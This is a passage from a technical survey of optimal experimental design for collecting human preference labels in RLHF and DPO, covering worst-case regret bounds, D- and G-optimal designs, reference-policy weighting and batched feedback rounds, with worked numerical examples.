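The theorem assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a linear reward, feature vectors and θ* of length at most 1, and T ≥ d². With 100,000 labels, the top of the usual range, the last condition allows only about 316 features. The last layer of the language model Gemma-7b has 3,072, which would require 9.4 million labels. A developer would have to compress the features first, and the linear assumption might not hold for the compressed version.

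The bound also applies only to the choice among responses in the pool. Han and colleagues note that most existing designs target preference or reward learning rather than the final policy.

### What "matching" bounds establish

The lower bound of Scheid and colleagues has similar conditions, d ≥ 16 and T ≥ d². For every method there is then some pool and some θ* with regret of at least

d · e⁻⁵/(4√T).

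In the construction, every feature of a response is either 1/√d or −1/√d, and a prompt has a response for every combination of signs. Each weight in θ* is √(d/T) or −√(d/T). Weights this small barely affect what raters choose, so even after T labels, the average probability of getting a weight's sign wrong is at least a fixed positive constant. Each wrong sign lowers the reward by at least 1/√T. Since there are d weights, the expected total loss is at least a constant times d/√T.

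The argument also applies to methods with online feedback, because it does not depend on the developer choosing the comparisons in advance. In the worst case, feedback can therefore reduce the regret only by constant and logarithmic factors, which is the main reason the relaxation works.

The constants in the upper and lower bounds, however, are far apart. For d = 100 and T = 1,000,000 labels, the upper bound on the expected regret is about 10. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so regret can never exceed 2, and the bound is useless until it falls below 2 at about 33 million labels. The lower bound for the same d and T is about 0.00017, which is about 59,000 times smaller than the upper bound. Because regret shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, the number needed for a given regret is uncertain by a factor of more than three billion.

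Scheid and colleagues say that their bounds match up to constant and logarithmic factors, meaning that both scale the same way with d and T apart from those factors. For example, no method can achieve a regret of order √(d/T) for every pool and every θ*. But both theorems would still be true if another method needed only a hundredth as many labels as ODPO at every budget.

For realistic pools, even the order d/√T is probably pessimistic. Mukherjee and colleagues note that in linear regression with n observations and finitely many feature vectors, the bound on squared prediction error improves from order d²/n to order d/n times the logarithm of the number of vectors. For 660,000 comparisons, this logarithm is about 13, well below d = 100. The hard case in the lower bound has 2^100 responses to a single prompt when d = 100, so the logarithm is nearly as large as d and the improvement disappears.

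A worst-case guarantee also doesn't get tighter when the problem is easy. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), which counts ODPO among the methods based on G- and D-optimal criteria, claims the first problem-dependent bound on the number of labels in active preference learning. When reward differences are limited, the bound's leading term is close to a lower bound, up to a constant that depends on the limit.

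### Why the whole pool has to come first

The previous section's impossibility result for prompts that arrive one at a time uses an example with two features. The first T − 1 prompts each have two responses, with feature vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The last prompt's two responses have feature vectors (0, 1) and (0, −1), and θ* is either (0, 1) or (0, −1).

If a method must choose a pair for each prompt before seeing the next one, its first T − 1 labels are coin flips, because the first weight is zero. Only the label on the last prompt gives information about θ*. The rater picks the better response 88% of the time, so the method gets the last prompt wrong with probability 12% and loses 2 when it does. Its expected loss is therefore 0.24, regardless of T.

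If the developer has the whole pool, the G-optimal design gives half of the labels to the last prompt. With T = 100, that prompt gets 50 labels, which makes a mistake practically impossible. The example is adversarial and would rarely arise when later prompts resemble earlier ones. Scheid and colleagues allow such sequences because they find it hard to justify assumptions about how the features of language-model responses are distributed.

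### Lists of responses and very large pools

Mukherjee and colleagues extend the design from pairs to lists of K responses to the same prompt. The rater either scores each response or ranks the whole list. The Plackett-Luce model describes the rankings: the rater picks a favourite with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then picks a favourite from those that remain, and so on. For K = 2 this is the Bradley-Terry model.

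Each list i becomes a matrix Aᵢ whose columns are the features of the responses if the rater scores them, or all K(K−1)/2 feature differences if the rater ranks them. The design matrix is V(π) = Σ π(i) AᵢAᵢᵀ. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem still holds with the trace of AᵢᵀV(π)⁻¹Aᵢ in place of bᵀV(π)⁻¹b, so the developer can again maximize log det V(π) without any labels. They call this method Dope (D-optimal preference elicitation). For rankings with K = 2, its design is the same as ODPO's.

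Their goal is to put all the responses to every prompt in the right order. The ranking loss counts the pairs of responses in the wrong order, summed over all prompts. If raters score n lists, and the noise in each score has a standard scale, the expected ranking loss is at most

2 Σ exp(−Δ²n/(8d)),

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses to the same prompt and Δ is the reward gap of each pair. The gaps from best-arm identification reappear here, but only in the bound. The design ignores them, and the loss still falls exponentially as labels accumulate.

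A developer can't use this formula to set a budget without knowing the gaps, and the budgets it gives are large. For d = 36 and a gap of 0.1, bringing a pair's contribution below 1% takes about 150,000 lists. The bound for rankings is weaker. Each term is exp(−Δ²n/(CK⁴d) + d), with an unspecified constant C, so the bound gives no guarantee until n is at least of order K⁴d²/Δ². The bound also gets worse as the lists get longer, although a ranking of more responses contains more information. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on K may not be tight.

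The experiments give a more useful idea of the savings. They compared Dope with random sampling, APO, and designs that represent each list by its average features. The table shows how many ranked lists Dope needed to reach the lowest loss of its closest competitor, averaged over 100 runs.

| Data | Prompts | Responses per list | Features | Lists for closest competitor | Lists for Dope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
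| Synthetic | 400 | 4 | 36 | 100 | 60 |
| Nectar | 2,000 | 5 | 100 | 500 | 150 |
| Anthropic | 2,000 | 2 | 36 | 1,000 | 300 |

Nectar and the Anthropic dataset contain real prompts and responses, but the raters in these experiments are simulated. Mukherjee and colleagues compressed 768-dimensional text embeddings to ten or six numbers and built the features from products of prompt and response embeddings. They then fitted θ* to the real preferences and generated new rankings from the fitted model. The results therefore show how much Dope saves when the linear model is exactly right, and don't measure how much it would save with human raters.

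A question with 100 candidate answers has about 17 trillion possible lists of ten, so Frank-Wolfe can't check them all for the best next step. In *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024) sample lists at random at each step and shift budget to the best one in the sample. The value of a list is the sum of bᵀV(π)⁻¹b over its pairs, so the algorithm can compute the 4,950 pair values once per step and add up the relevant ones for each sampled list.

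This randomized version, DopeWolfe, provably converges to the optimal design. In the worst case, the number of steps grows with the ratio of possible lists to lists sampled at each step, because the proof assumes no progress when the sample misses the best list. With 17 trillion lists and samples of 100,000, that ratio is 170 million. In practice, about 100 steps were typically enough. For a question with 161,700 possible lists of three, 100 steps took 165 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors.

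Thekumparampil and colleagues also tested DopeWolfe with real rankings from two search datasets. A reward fitted to the lists it chose always ordered the answers better than one fitted to uniformly sampled lists. Real rankings are better evidence than simulated feedback, though the answers were search results rather than language model responses. Each question also had one fixed ranking, so asking about the same list twice would have added nothing, and the test gives little evidence about repeated labels.

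For pairs, the developer usually doesn't need random sampling. A full pass over 660,000 feature differences with d = 100 takes about 7 billion multiplications, which a modern computer can do in seconds. Sampling becomes necessary for lists, whose number grows very quickly with K.

### The cost of leaving out σ′

ODPO and Dope both leave out σ′, the factor that measures how informative each label is. Both assume that θ* and the feature vectors have length at most 1, which limits reward gaps to 2 and so keeps σ′ between about 0.105 and 0.25.

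Scheid and colleagues round the lower limit on σ′ down to 0.1 and divide by it in their proof, which contributes a factor of 10 to the constant of 30. Moving the estimate inside the unit ball contributes a factor of 2, and allowing an approximate design contributes a factor of 1.5. If θ* could have length 3, gaps could reach 6, σ′ could fall to about 0.0025, and the factor of 10 would become about 400.

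The same assumption limits how much precision the design can lose by ignoring σ′. With σ′ at its lowest, the largest variance under the G-optimal design is d/0.105 per unit of budget. With σ′ at its highest, no design can get below d/0.25. Ignoring σ′ therefore requires at most 0.25/0.105, or about 2.4, times as many labels for the same worst-case precision in large samples. If gaps could reach 5, this limit would be about 38.

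Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that designs without σ′ are not guaranteed to be optimal. That is true for the actual θ*, but Scheid and colleagues claim optimality only in the worst case and up to constants. Liu and colleagues include σ′ by estimating θ after each label and using that estimate to choose the next comparison. Their method also chooses the rater, because they assume that some raters are more reliable than others on some topics. It needs online feedback, so it can't replace ODPO when the developer has to order all the labels at once.

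Mukherjee and colleagues measured how much knowing θ* would help. In a simulation with two responses per prompt and 500 labels, the worst squared prediction error was 15.8 for Dope and 9.2 for a design computed with the true θ*. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so Dope would need about 1.7 times as many labels to match the other design's error. Dope's ranking loss was 0.107, compared with 0.092 for the other design.

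An estimate of θ* was much less useful than the true value. Using the first 100 labels to estimate θ* and designing the remaining 400 around the estimate raised the worst error to 100.4. Using the first 400 labels for the estimate brought it down to 19.8, which was still worse than ignoring σ′. With 300 or 400 initial labels, the ranking loss was about the same as Dope's.

Mukherjee and colleagues also write that Das and colleagues analysed a version of APO that uses an estimate of θ* but tested one that doesn't. If so, the gains over random sampling in those experiments, whose source was unclear in the previous section, came from the features and not the labels.

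Liu and colleagues found a larger benefit from σ′ in their own simulation, which used five features and 1,000 labels. Their fairest comparison is between a label-free design, representing the methods of Scheid and colleagues and Mukherjee and colleagues, and a version of their own method that chooses comparisons but picks raters at random. The determinant of the estimate's covariance was 11 times as large for the label-free design, equivalent to about 1.6 times the variance in each of the five dimensions. Random sampling's variance was 3.3 times that of the label-free design in each dimension.

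Two features of this simulation favour including σ′. Reward gaps multiplied by the rater's reliability can reach about 3.1, above the limit of 2 that ODPO assumes. Also, unlike the label-free design, the method with σ′ accounts for the assigned rater's reliability when it picks a comparison.

The advantage did not carry over consistently to language-model data. Liu and colleagues took 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset that records who gave each judgement, computed 3,072 features with Gemma-7b, and let each method select up to 5,000 labels. They measured how often the fitted reward preferred the better response on nine benchmark tasks, with labels arriving in batches of 50 or 100. The label-free design was more accurate than the version with σ′ in 11 of the 18 results. For instance, it scored 85.5% against 78.2% on the easy part of AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, with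 batches of 100, but 51.1% against 58.3% on C++ problems with batches of 50. One possible explanation is that a few thousand labels are too few to estimate 3,072 weights, so the estimated σ′ is mostly noise.

But the label-free design did not clearly beat random sampling either. It was more accurate in 10 of the 18 results. Liu and colleagues also used each fitted reward to pick one of the two to four responses to each PRISM question, then averaged the scores people had given the chosen responses. With batches of 50, the average was 68.76 for the label-free design and 68.71 for random sampling. With batches of 100, it was 68.73 for the label-free design and 69.27 for random sampling.

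These tests are far outside the conditions of the regret bound. Scheid and colleagues report no experiments. The evidence that a label-free design saves labels therefore comes mostly from simulations, which have at most 100 features and a reward constructed to be linear, and from the search rankings of Thekumparampil and colleagues.

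## Using the starting model as a first guess of the reward

The worst-case designs of the previous section use only the features of the responses. A developer also has the starting model, or reference policy, and knows that preference training penalizes moving away from it. If the trained model will end up near the reference policy, the developer can choose the comparisons that would be best for the reference policy and expect them to be nearly best for the trained model. Han and colleagues base a selection method for DPO on this idea.

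They also judge a selection differently. Scheid and colleagues look at the reward lost when the developer picks one response per prompt, whereas Han and colleagues look at the policy that comes out of training, which assigns a probability to every response. They score a policy π by

J(π) = average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where KL(π‖π₀), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over responses drawn from π. This is the distance penalty from the first section. The target policy π* maximizes J, and the loss of a trained policy π̂ is J(π*) − J(π̂).

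### From noisy labels to a worse policy

Two matrices determine this loss. The first describes the target policy and measures how much a parameter error in each direction would change the response probabilities. The second describes the selection and measures how much information the labels provide about each direction. A good selection provides the most information about the directions in which errors would change the probabilities most.

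The formulas are simplest for a policy of the form π_θ(y|x) ∝ exp(⟨θ, ψ(x,y)⟩). Here θ describes a policy and no longer a reward, with θ₀ for the reference policy and θ* for the target. If the reward is ⟨η, ψ(x,y)⟩ for some unknown weights η, then θ* = θ₀ + η/β. The two matrices are:

- I(θ), the Fisher information of the policy, which is the covariance of the features ψ(x,y) when y is drawn from π_θ, averaged over prompts.
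- Σ_D = β² Σ D(b) b bᵀ, where D(b) is the share of labels that the design D gives to the comparison with feature difference b. Apart from the factor β², this is the design matrix per label from the previous section.

Han and colleagues show that the loss equals β · KL(π̂‖π*), averaged over prompts. This follows from substituting the first section's formula for π* into the definition of J. If e = θ̂ − θ* is the error in the fitted parameter, then for small errors the divergence is about ½ eᵀI(θ*)e, so the loss is about

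(β/2) · eᵀ I(θ*) e.

The selection enters through the size of e. A label on b carries information σ′β² b bᵀ about θ, where σ′ is again the factor that shrinks as raters become more predictable. If σ′ is never below some κ and never above 1/4, then in large samples the covariance of e lies between 4Σ_D†/n and Σ_D†/(κn). (The dagger marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts Σ_D along the directions that the comparisons can reveal and is zero elsewhere.) The average of eᵀI(θ*)e is the trace of I(θ*) times the covariance of e. Up to constants, the expected loss is therefore

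tr(I(θ*) Σ_D†) / n.

The loss shrinks like 1/n, whereas the regret in the previous section shrank like 1/√n. J is flat at its maximum, so a small error lowers J only in proportion to its square, and halving the loss takes twice as many labels instead of four times as many. But the reward errors must be small relative to β, because DPO divides them by β when it converts them into probabilities. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.1 in a reward difference becomes an error of 1 in the log-odds between two responses.

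Han and colleagues use the Van Trees inequality to show that no other way of using the same labels can do better by more than a constant factor. The inequality applies when θ* is drawn from a probability distribution, the prior. It bounds the average squared error of any estimator from below by the inverse of the sum of the information in the labels and the information in the prior. The labels contribute at most nΣ_D/4. Once n is large enough for the prior to contribute at most half of that, the error is at least 8/(3n) times the inverse of Σ_D. Weighting this bound by I(θ*) gives the same trace as before, now averaged over the prior.

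The upper and lower bounds are further apart for neural networks. When the policy is not linear in its features, the constant in the upper bound includes a factor that the lower bound lacks, the number of directions to be learned divided by the allowed probability of failure. With 128 directions and a 5% chance of failure, this factor is 2,560. The trace is still a sensible way to rank designs, but these bounds prove one design better than another only if their traces differ by more than the gap between the constants.

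### Designing for the model at hand

The best design minimizes the trace at θ*, but the developer doesn't know θ*. The linear bandit problem has the same obstacle. The obstacle is milder for linear policies because Σ_D doesn't depend on θ, so the developer needs θ* only to find out which errors matter.

Han and colleagues replace θ* with θ₀ and minimize tr(I(θ₀)Σ_D†). This requires no labels, and the problem is convex, so the Frank-Wolfe algorithm solves it much as it solves the G-optimal problem.

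Setting θ* = θ₀ amounts to setting η = 0, which means that raters have no preference between any two responses. If this were literally true, preference training would be pointless, but statisticians often use it as a first guess for two-option choices, for example in *Optimal 2^K Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (2019). The reference policy adds the weight matrix I(θ₀), which directs labels towards differences between responses that the model is likely to produce.

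The guarantee depends on r₀, the distance between θ₀ and θ*. At the true θ*, the trace of the resulting design is at most C_plug(r₀)² times the smallest possible trace. The factor is squared because the proof changes the parameter twice, from θ* to θ₀ for the chosen design and from θ₀ back to θ* for the ideal design, and each change multiplies the bound by C_plug(r₀).

### Three responses to one prompt

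Suppose the reference policy gives three responses A, B and C the probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and each response has its own parameter. The trace then has a simple form. Leaving out a factor of 1/β² that is the same for every design, it is

Σ pᵢpⱼRᵢⱼ,

summed over the three pairs. Rᵢⱼ is the effective resistance between responses i and j in an electrical circuit in which every pair is joined by a wire, and the conductance of the wire is the pair's share of the labels. Resistance is a good picture of uncertainty because labels on A–C and C–B also say something about A versus B, just as current can flow from A to B through C.

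Estimation error is known to depend on graph resistance. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) proves that, once each pair has enough comparisons, the error of the best possible Bradley-Terry estimate grows with the square root of the whole graph's resistance, up to logarithmic factors. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) bounds the error for a single pair by a term that depends on that pair's effective resistance, plus a term for how well connected the whole graph is.

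If each pair gets a third of the labels, each wire has a resistance of 3. Between any two responses, the direct path has a resistance of 3 and the path through the third response has a resistance of 6. These paths are parallel, so the effective resistance is 2. The trace is 2 × (0.08 + 0.08 + 0.01) = 0.340. This even split is also the G-optimal design, because every pair has the same uncertainty.

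A developer might instead draw two different responses from the reference policy for each comparison. A–B and A–C then get 48.9% of the labels each, and B–C gets 2.2%. The trace rises to 0.351, which is slightly worse than ignoring the probabilities. The best design gives A–B and A–C 40.5% each and B–C 19%, for a trace of 0.325. B–C has a weight of only 0.01 in the sum, but its labels also help compare A with B through C, and A with C through B.

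The number of labels needed to reach a given loss is proportional to the trace, so the best design needs 4% fewer labels than the even split. The saving grows with the number of responses. With twelve responses, one with probability 0.8 and the rest sharing 0.2 equally, the same calculation shows that the best design needs 20% fewer labels than the even split and 25% fewer than drawing pairs from the reference policy.

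These figures assume that the target policy is the reference policy. If raters instead mildly prefer C, choosing it over A 60% of the time, and B's reward is halfway between the other two, then C's reward is 0.416 higher than A's. With β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of C against A by 64, and the target probabilities become 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The table shows the trace of each design for both targets, including a fourth design discussed below.

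| Design | Labels on A–B, A–C, B–C | Trace if the target is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | Trace if the target is (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| Pairs drawn from the reference policy | 49%, 49%, 2% | 0.351 | 0.476 |
| Best for the reference policy | 40.5%, 40.5%, 19% | 0.325 | 0.372 |
| Best on average over both targets | 30%, 40%, 30% | 0.336 | 0.336 |

A wrong guess adds more labels here than a right guess saves. The design for the reference policy needs 4% fewer labels than the even split when the guess is right and 10% more when it is wrong. Still, 10% is a modest increase, given that the wrong guess was completely wrong about the model's most likely response.

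The proven factor doesn't help predict how much worse the design will be than the best one. C_plug(r₀) is a product of two constants, and the one that bounds the change in I(θ) covers every policy training can reach, so it doesn't shrink as r₀ goes to zero. In the three-response example it is at least 6,144. Squared, it allows the design to be 38 million times worse than the best one, even when θ₀ = θ* and the design is the best one.

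A tighter bound holds for one prompt and a linear policy. Let Δ be the difference between the highest and lowest reward. Each product pᵢpⱼ changes by some factor, and the largest of these factors is at most exp(2Δ/β) times the smallest. The design's trace is then at most exp(2Δ/β) times the smallest possible trace. This bound goes to 1 as Δ/β goes to zero, but it is very loose for large changes. When the target moves to C, the bound is 4,096 and the actual factor is 1.15.

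### How far the target is from the start

Han and colleagues justify using θ₀ on the grounds that training starts from the reference policy and the KL penalty keeps the learned policy close to it. Whether the penalty does so depends on β. For linear policies, r₀ is exactly ‖η‖/β, so the penalty keeps the target close only if β is large compared with the differences in reward.

Suppose a response has a reference probability of 0.1 and a reward 1 higher than every other response, so that raters choose it over any other 73% of the time. The target policy gives it a probability of 0.12 with β = 5, 0.23 with β = 1, and above 0.999 with β = 0.1. Han and colleagues use β = 0.1 in their largest experiment. At that setting, even a moderate preference moves the target far from the reference policy, so the penalty gives little reason to expect a small r₀.

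The argument is stronger when the responses are all of similar quality. For example, a developer making small adjustments to the tone of a well-trained model can expect small differences in reward. The argument is weaker when training is meant to teach the model something it rarely does. Even then, a short training run might leave the model near its starting point, but this doesn't restore the guarantee, which measures loss against the target policy rather than the policy that training produced.

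When the target is far away, the reference policy often rarely produces the good responses. I(θ₀) gives such a response little weight if it is in the pool, and no design can select it if it isn't. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove that a policy can minimize the DPO loss while assigning almost any probabilities to responses that never appear in the data, because the loss is never evaluated on them. Their analysis of a single training step implies that the relative log-probability of such a response doesn't change.

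Real models don't treat every response separately, as Kim and colleagues also saw in an experiment. After one training step on a single comparison, the model became more likely to produce both the preferred response and another response with a similar meaning. So training can reach some responses outside the pool, but the developer doesn't control how. Their remedy requires more than one round of training, because it updates both the reference policy and the source of the responses between rounds.

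A developer with some older feedback can make a better guess than θ₀. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, derive nearly the same criterion, the trace of a policy covariance times an inverse information matrix, and evaluate it at a parameter fitted to earlier feedback. Using a fitted parameter also lets them keep σ′, which Han and colleagues absorb into the constants. Their lower bound has an exact leading constant that a suitable estimator attains, so for large samples it gives the size of the loss as well as its rate. However, the bound covers only parameters within order 1/√n of the guess.

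### Averaging over several guesses

Instead of committing to one θ, the developer can put a prior ρ on θ* and minimize the average trace

E[tr(I(θ) Σ_D†(θ))], with θ drawn from ρ.

Han and colleagues' lower bound contains this exact average, but they use the prior only in the proof and design for θ₀ alone. For linear policies, the developer can design for the average by replacing the weight matrix I(θ₀) with Ī, the average of I(θ) over the prior, and running the same algorithm. This works because Σ_D is the same for every θ, so the average trace equals tr(Ī Σ_D†).

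The last row of the table shows the effect in the three-response example. The prior assigns equal probability to the reference probabilities and to the target in which A and C are swapped. The resulting design puts 40% of the labels on A–C, the only pair that matters under both targets, and 30% on each of the others. Under either target, its trace is 0.336, which is better than the even split but a smaller gain than the design for θ₀ achieves when the guess is right.

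If the prior also includes the case where B takes over, and all three cases are equally likely, the three pairs have equal average weights and the best design is the even split. So a developer who has no idea which response will take over gets the worst-case design, at least in this symmetric example. A more informative prior moves the best design away from the even split.

It is hard to find a useful prior. One could come from preferences collected for an earlier model, or from rewards fitted to several different groups of raters. The prior should be wide enough to include large changes in the policy, because designing for θ₀ does badly in those cases. A prior concentrated near θ₀ gives nearly the same design as θ₀ itself, so it adds almost no protection. Unlike the G-optimal design, averaging over a prior doesn't protect against a θ* that is very unlikely under that prior.

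### Experiments with the reference policy as the guess

Han and colleagues first run simulations with a known θ*, so they can compare their design with the oracle design that minimizes the trace at θ*. In the simplest simulation, a policy is a list of probabilities over a fixed set of items. The reference probabilities are very uneven, and the rewards are close together. The design computed from θ₀ performed almost exactly as well as the oracle, and both were clearly better than spreading the labels evenly over all pairs. Drawing pairs from the reference policy did poorly and hardly improved with more labels.

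This simulation also tests against the worst-case design, because an even spread over all pairs of items is G-optimal when every item has its own parameter. The weight matrix therefore does help here. But rewards that are close together favour the guess, because they keep the target near the reference policy.

A second simulation used prompts and responses with features and again used a concentrated reference policy. The design for θ₀ stayed close to the oracle at every budget. Sampling evenly was less efficient when labels were few, and drawing pairs from the reference policy was worse and more variable. Han and colleagues don't report a simulation in which the preferences strongly contradict the reference policy, so we can't tell how quickly the advantage disappears in that case.

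In the experiments with language models, the weight matrix has to be approximated. The model's last hidden state serves as the features of a response, and a linear function of these features is fitted to the log-probabilities that the model assigns. The fitted values are then converted into probabilities over the candidate responses to each prompt, and the covariance of the features is computed under those probabilities. This weighting is questionable when the candidates are sampled from the reference policy, because likely responses already appear more often in the sample and weighting them by their probability counts this twice.

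The first of these experiments used GPT-2-large, fine-tuned on film reviews from IMDb, with a sentiment classifier as the measure of reward. There were two tasks:

- Choosing prompts. The model wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the design selected 175 of the resulting comparisons. The baseline took the first 175.
- Choosing responses. The model wrote eight responses to each of 175 prompts, and the design selected one of the 28 possible pairs for each prompt. The baseline compared the first two responses.

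They trained a policy with DPO on each selection at seven values of β from 0.05 to 5, then compared the average reward with the KL divergence from the reference policy. In both tasks, the selected comparisons gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence. The averages cover 30 independent runs for prompts and 80 for responses, each with newly sampled data, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Because the data are new each time, taking the first items amounts to random selection, which is common practice but a weak baseline.

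The result is encouraging partly because the theory doesn't cover it. GPT-2-large's hidden states have 1,280 dimensions, and 175 labels can't determine that many parameters. Han and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity to the information matrix, as in the first section, to make it invertible.

The larger experiment used Pythia-2.8B and the 160,800 comparisons in the training set of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The design was computed from 128 compressed features and selected either 50% or 60% of the comparisons. The baseline took the same number from the start of the dataset. GPT-4.1 then judged whether each trained model's answers were better than the preferred answers in the dataset. The model trained on the design's selection beat the preferred answers more often than the baseline model did, at both selection sizes and at all three levels of randomness in generation.

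Each setting had 500 test prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, and the difference between two independent win rates has a standard error of about 3.2 points. A small lead in one setting would be weak evidence. Six leads in the same direction are more convincing, but the six comparisons aren't independent, because the same trained models were tested at all three levels of randomness. Han and colleagues also describe no repeated training runs for this experiment.

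The baseline is also weaker here than in the IMDb experiment. If the dataset stores its comparisons grouped by type, its first half will overrepresent some types, and a random sample would do better without any design. The budgets are also large, and a developer who can afford to label half the pool needs a selection method much less than one who can afford to label 1.5% of it.

This result is also imperfect evidence about offline selection, because Han and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia on the preferred responses from the whole training set before selecting anything. The reference policy had therefore learned from the labels of all 160,800 comparisons, including those the design later left out. Both arms started from this model, so the comparison between them is fair, but θ₀ is a better guess of θ* than a developer without labels could have made.

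Neither language-model experiment includes a design that uses only the features, such as ODPO or Dope. Some of the improvement over the baselines might come from spreading the labels over more directions, which those designs also do. Measuring what the reference policy contributes would require training on comparisons selected with log det V, at the same budgets and from the same pools.

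## Allowing a few rounds of feedback

The designs in the last two sections choose all T comparisons before any label comes back. APO, the method of Das and colleagues, refits its model after every label. Many schedules fall between one batch of T comparisons and T batches of one. They proceed in rounds. In each round, the developer sends out a batch for labeling, fits a model to the labels and uses the model to choose the next batch. The developer still has to choose each whole batch before any of its labels arrive, but knows more with each round.

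Labelling projects often collect feedback in a few rounds anyway. The weekly batches in Lambert's account of vendor contracts would make about six rounds if the developer used each week's labels to plan the next week's comparisons. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) describes collecting more preference data partway through training as standard practice, citing Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 and Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant. Developers do this because, as a model trains, its responses become less like the ones raters have already judged.

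New labels can improve the next batch in two ways. They can show which comparisons in the existing pool are worth labeling, as in XY-Adaptive. They can also be used to train a better model, which writes new responses for raters to compare. A fixed design can't include these new responses because it chooses only among those that already exist.

### Why a handful of batches can be enough

Researchers who study batched bandits ask how few batches a learner needs to do as well as one that adapts after every observation. They mostly measure cumulative regret, the reward lost over all T choices, including those made while learning. For linear bandits, *Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* (Ren, Jin and Xu, 2024) achieves the best worst-case order of regret with about log log T batches, and cites an earlier proof that fewer are not enough.

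Few batches are needed because each one allows the next to be much longer. After τ observations, the learner's choices fall short of the best option by roughly 1/√τ, ignoring constants. If it then commits to a batch of length τ′, it loses about τ′/√τ in total. Setting τ′ = √T · √τ keeps this loss to √T. With T = 1,000,000 and a first batch of 1,000, the next three batches can have 31,600, 178,000 and 422,000 choices, and a fifth covers the remaining 368,000. A billion choices would take six batches.

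Yes-or-no answers don't change the count. Sawarni, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity*, treat a family of models that includes the logistic one, and their learner fixes the length of every batch in advance. It uses a G-optimal design for the first batch, when it knows only the features. From then on it weights each option by an estimate of σ′ and drops options that are clearly worse than another. With M batches, the regret is of order

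T^(2^(M−1)/(2^M − 2)),

up to logarithmic factors. For T = 1,000,000 this is 10,000 with three batches, about 2,700 with four and about 1,600 with five, while unlimited batches would give 1,000. Most of the benefit of adapting comes from the first few updates.

Sawarni and colleagues' result depends on the assumption that each round's options are a random draw from a fixed distribution. *Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design* (Ruan, Yang and Zhou, 2020) shows that log log T batches are enough for linear rewards under the same assumption. If an adversary picks the options, the learner has to update about d log T times. *Contextual Slate GLM Bandits with Limited Adaptivity* (Goyal, Midigeshi and Sinha, 2026) also uses on the order of log log T batches when the learner must pick one item from each of several sets and sees a single reward for the combination.

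*Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026) proves that, for a class of smooth, nonlinear rewards, a learner still needs on the order of log log T batches even if it decides during the process when each one ends. The known counts are higher when the learner may choose its update times and faces adversarial options. For feedback with more than two possible outcomes, *Achieving Limited Adaptivity for Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (Midigeshi, 2025) reduces the number of updates from order log² T to order log T.

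Dueling bandits are closer to preference data, because the learner sees only which of two options won. The standard version has no features, so each option has to be learned separately. *Batched Dueling Bandits* (Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan, 2022) matches the best known sequential bounds, up to powers of log T, with order log T batches. These bounds depend on the gaps between options, and such guarantees take more rounds than worst-case ones. *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (2022) cites a proof that keeping regret to a power of log T takes at least order log T / log log T rounds. For a million comparisons, ignoring constants, this lower bound is about five rounds, and order log T is about 14.

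These counts don't carry over directly to labelling. Cumulative regret counts every bad option the learner tries, so a long first batch adds a lot of regret. In a labelling project, comparing two bad responses costs the same as any other comparison. For simple regret, Scheid and colleagues have shown that a single batch achieves the best worst-case order, so more rounds can help only on problems easier than the worst case.

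Ren and colleagues also prove a result that is more informative about those problems. Three batches are necessary and sufficient to reach the smallest possible regret, including its constant, as T goes to infinity. Their algorithm uses a D-optimal design for the first batch. For the second, it allocates observations using the estimated gaps, much as the oracle allocation would use the true gaps. If the best option is then clear, the algorithm uses the rest of the budget on that option, which requires no further learning, so a labelling project could stop after two batches. This suggests that two rounds of labels may capture most of the benefit of feedback when labels are plentiful, although the theorem is about cumulative regret and very large T.

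A second round can do harm when there are few labels. In the simulation by Mukherjee and colleagues, a design built around an estimate from the first 100 labels did much worse than one that used no labels.

### Coverage as a number

The bandit results take the options as given. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study what happens when the model that writes the responses improves between rounds. (They are a different group from the Kim and colleagues of the previous section.)

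They consider policies of the form π_θ(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(⟨θ, ψ(x,y)⟩), where π₀ is the reference policy, which they call the base policy and which has θ = 0. The target policy has θ = θ*, where θ* is the vector of reward weights divided by β and lies within distance R of zero. For any policy π, let V(π) be the covariance of the features of its responses, averaged over prompts. V(π_θ) is the matrix I(θ) from the previous section. V(π) also describes what can be learned from labels, because if both responses in a comparison come from π, the average of b bᵀ is 2V(π).

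The coverage of the target π* by π is the smallest number C for which

vᵀV(π*)v ≤ C · vᵀV(π)v for every direction v.

In words, the target's responses vary at most C times as much as π's in any direction. A large C means poor coverage. Kim and colleagues use the largest C over all starting policies within distance R of the target. This value is at most e^(2R) and may be much smaller.

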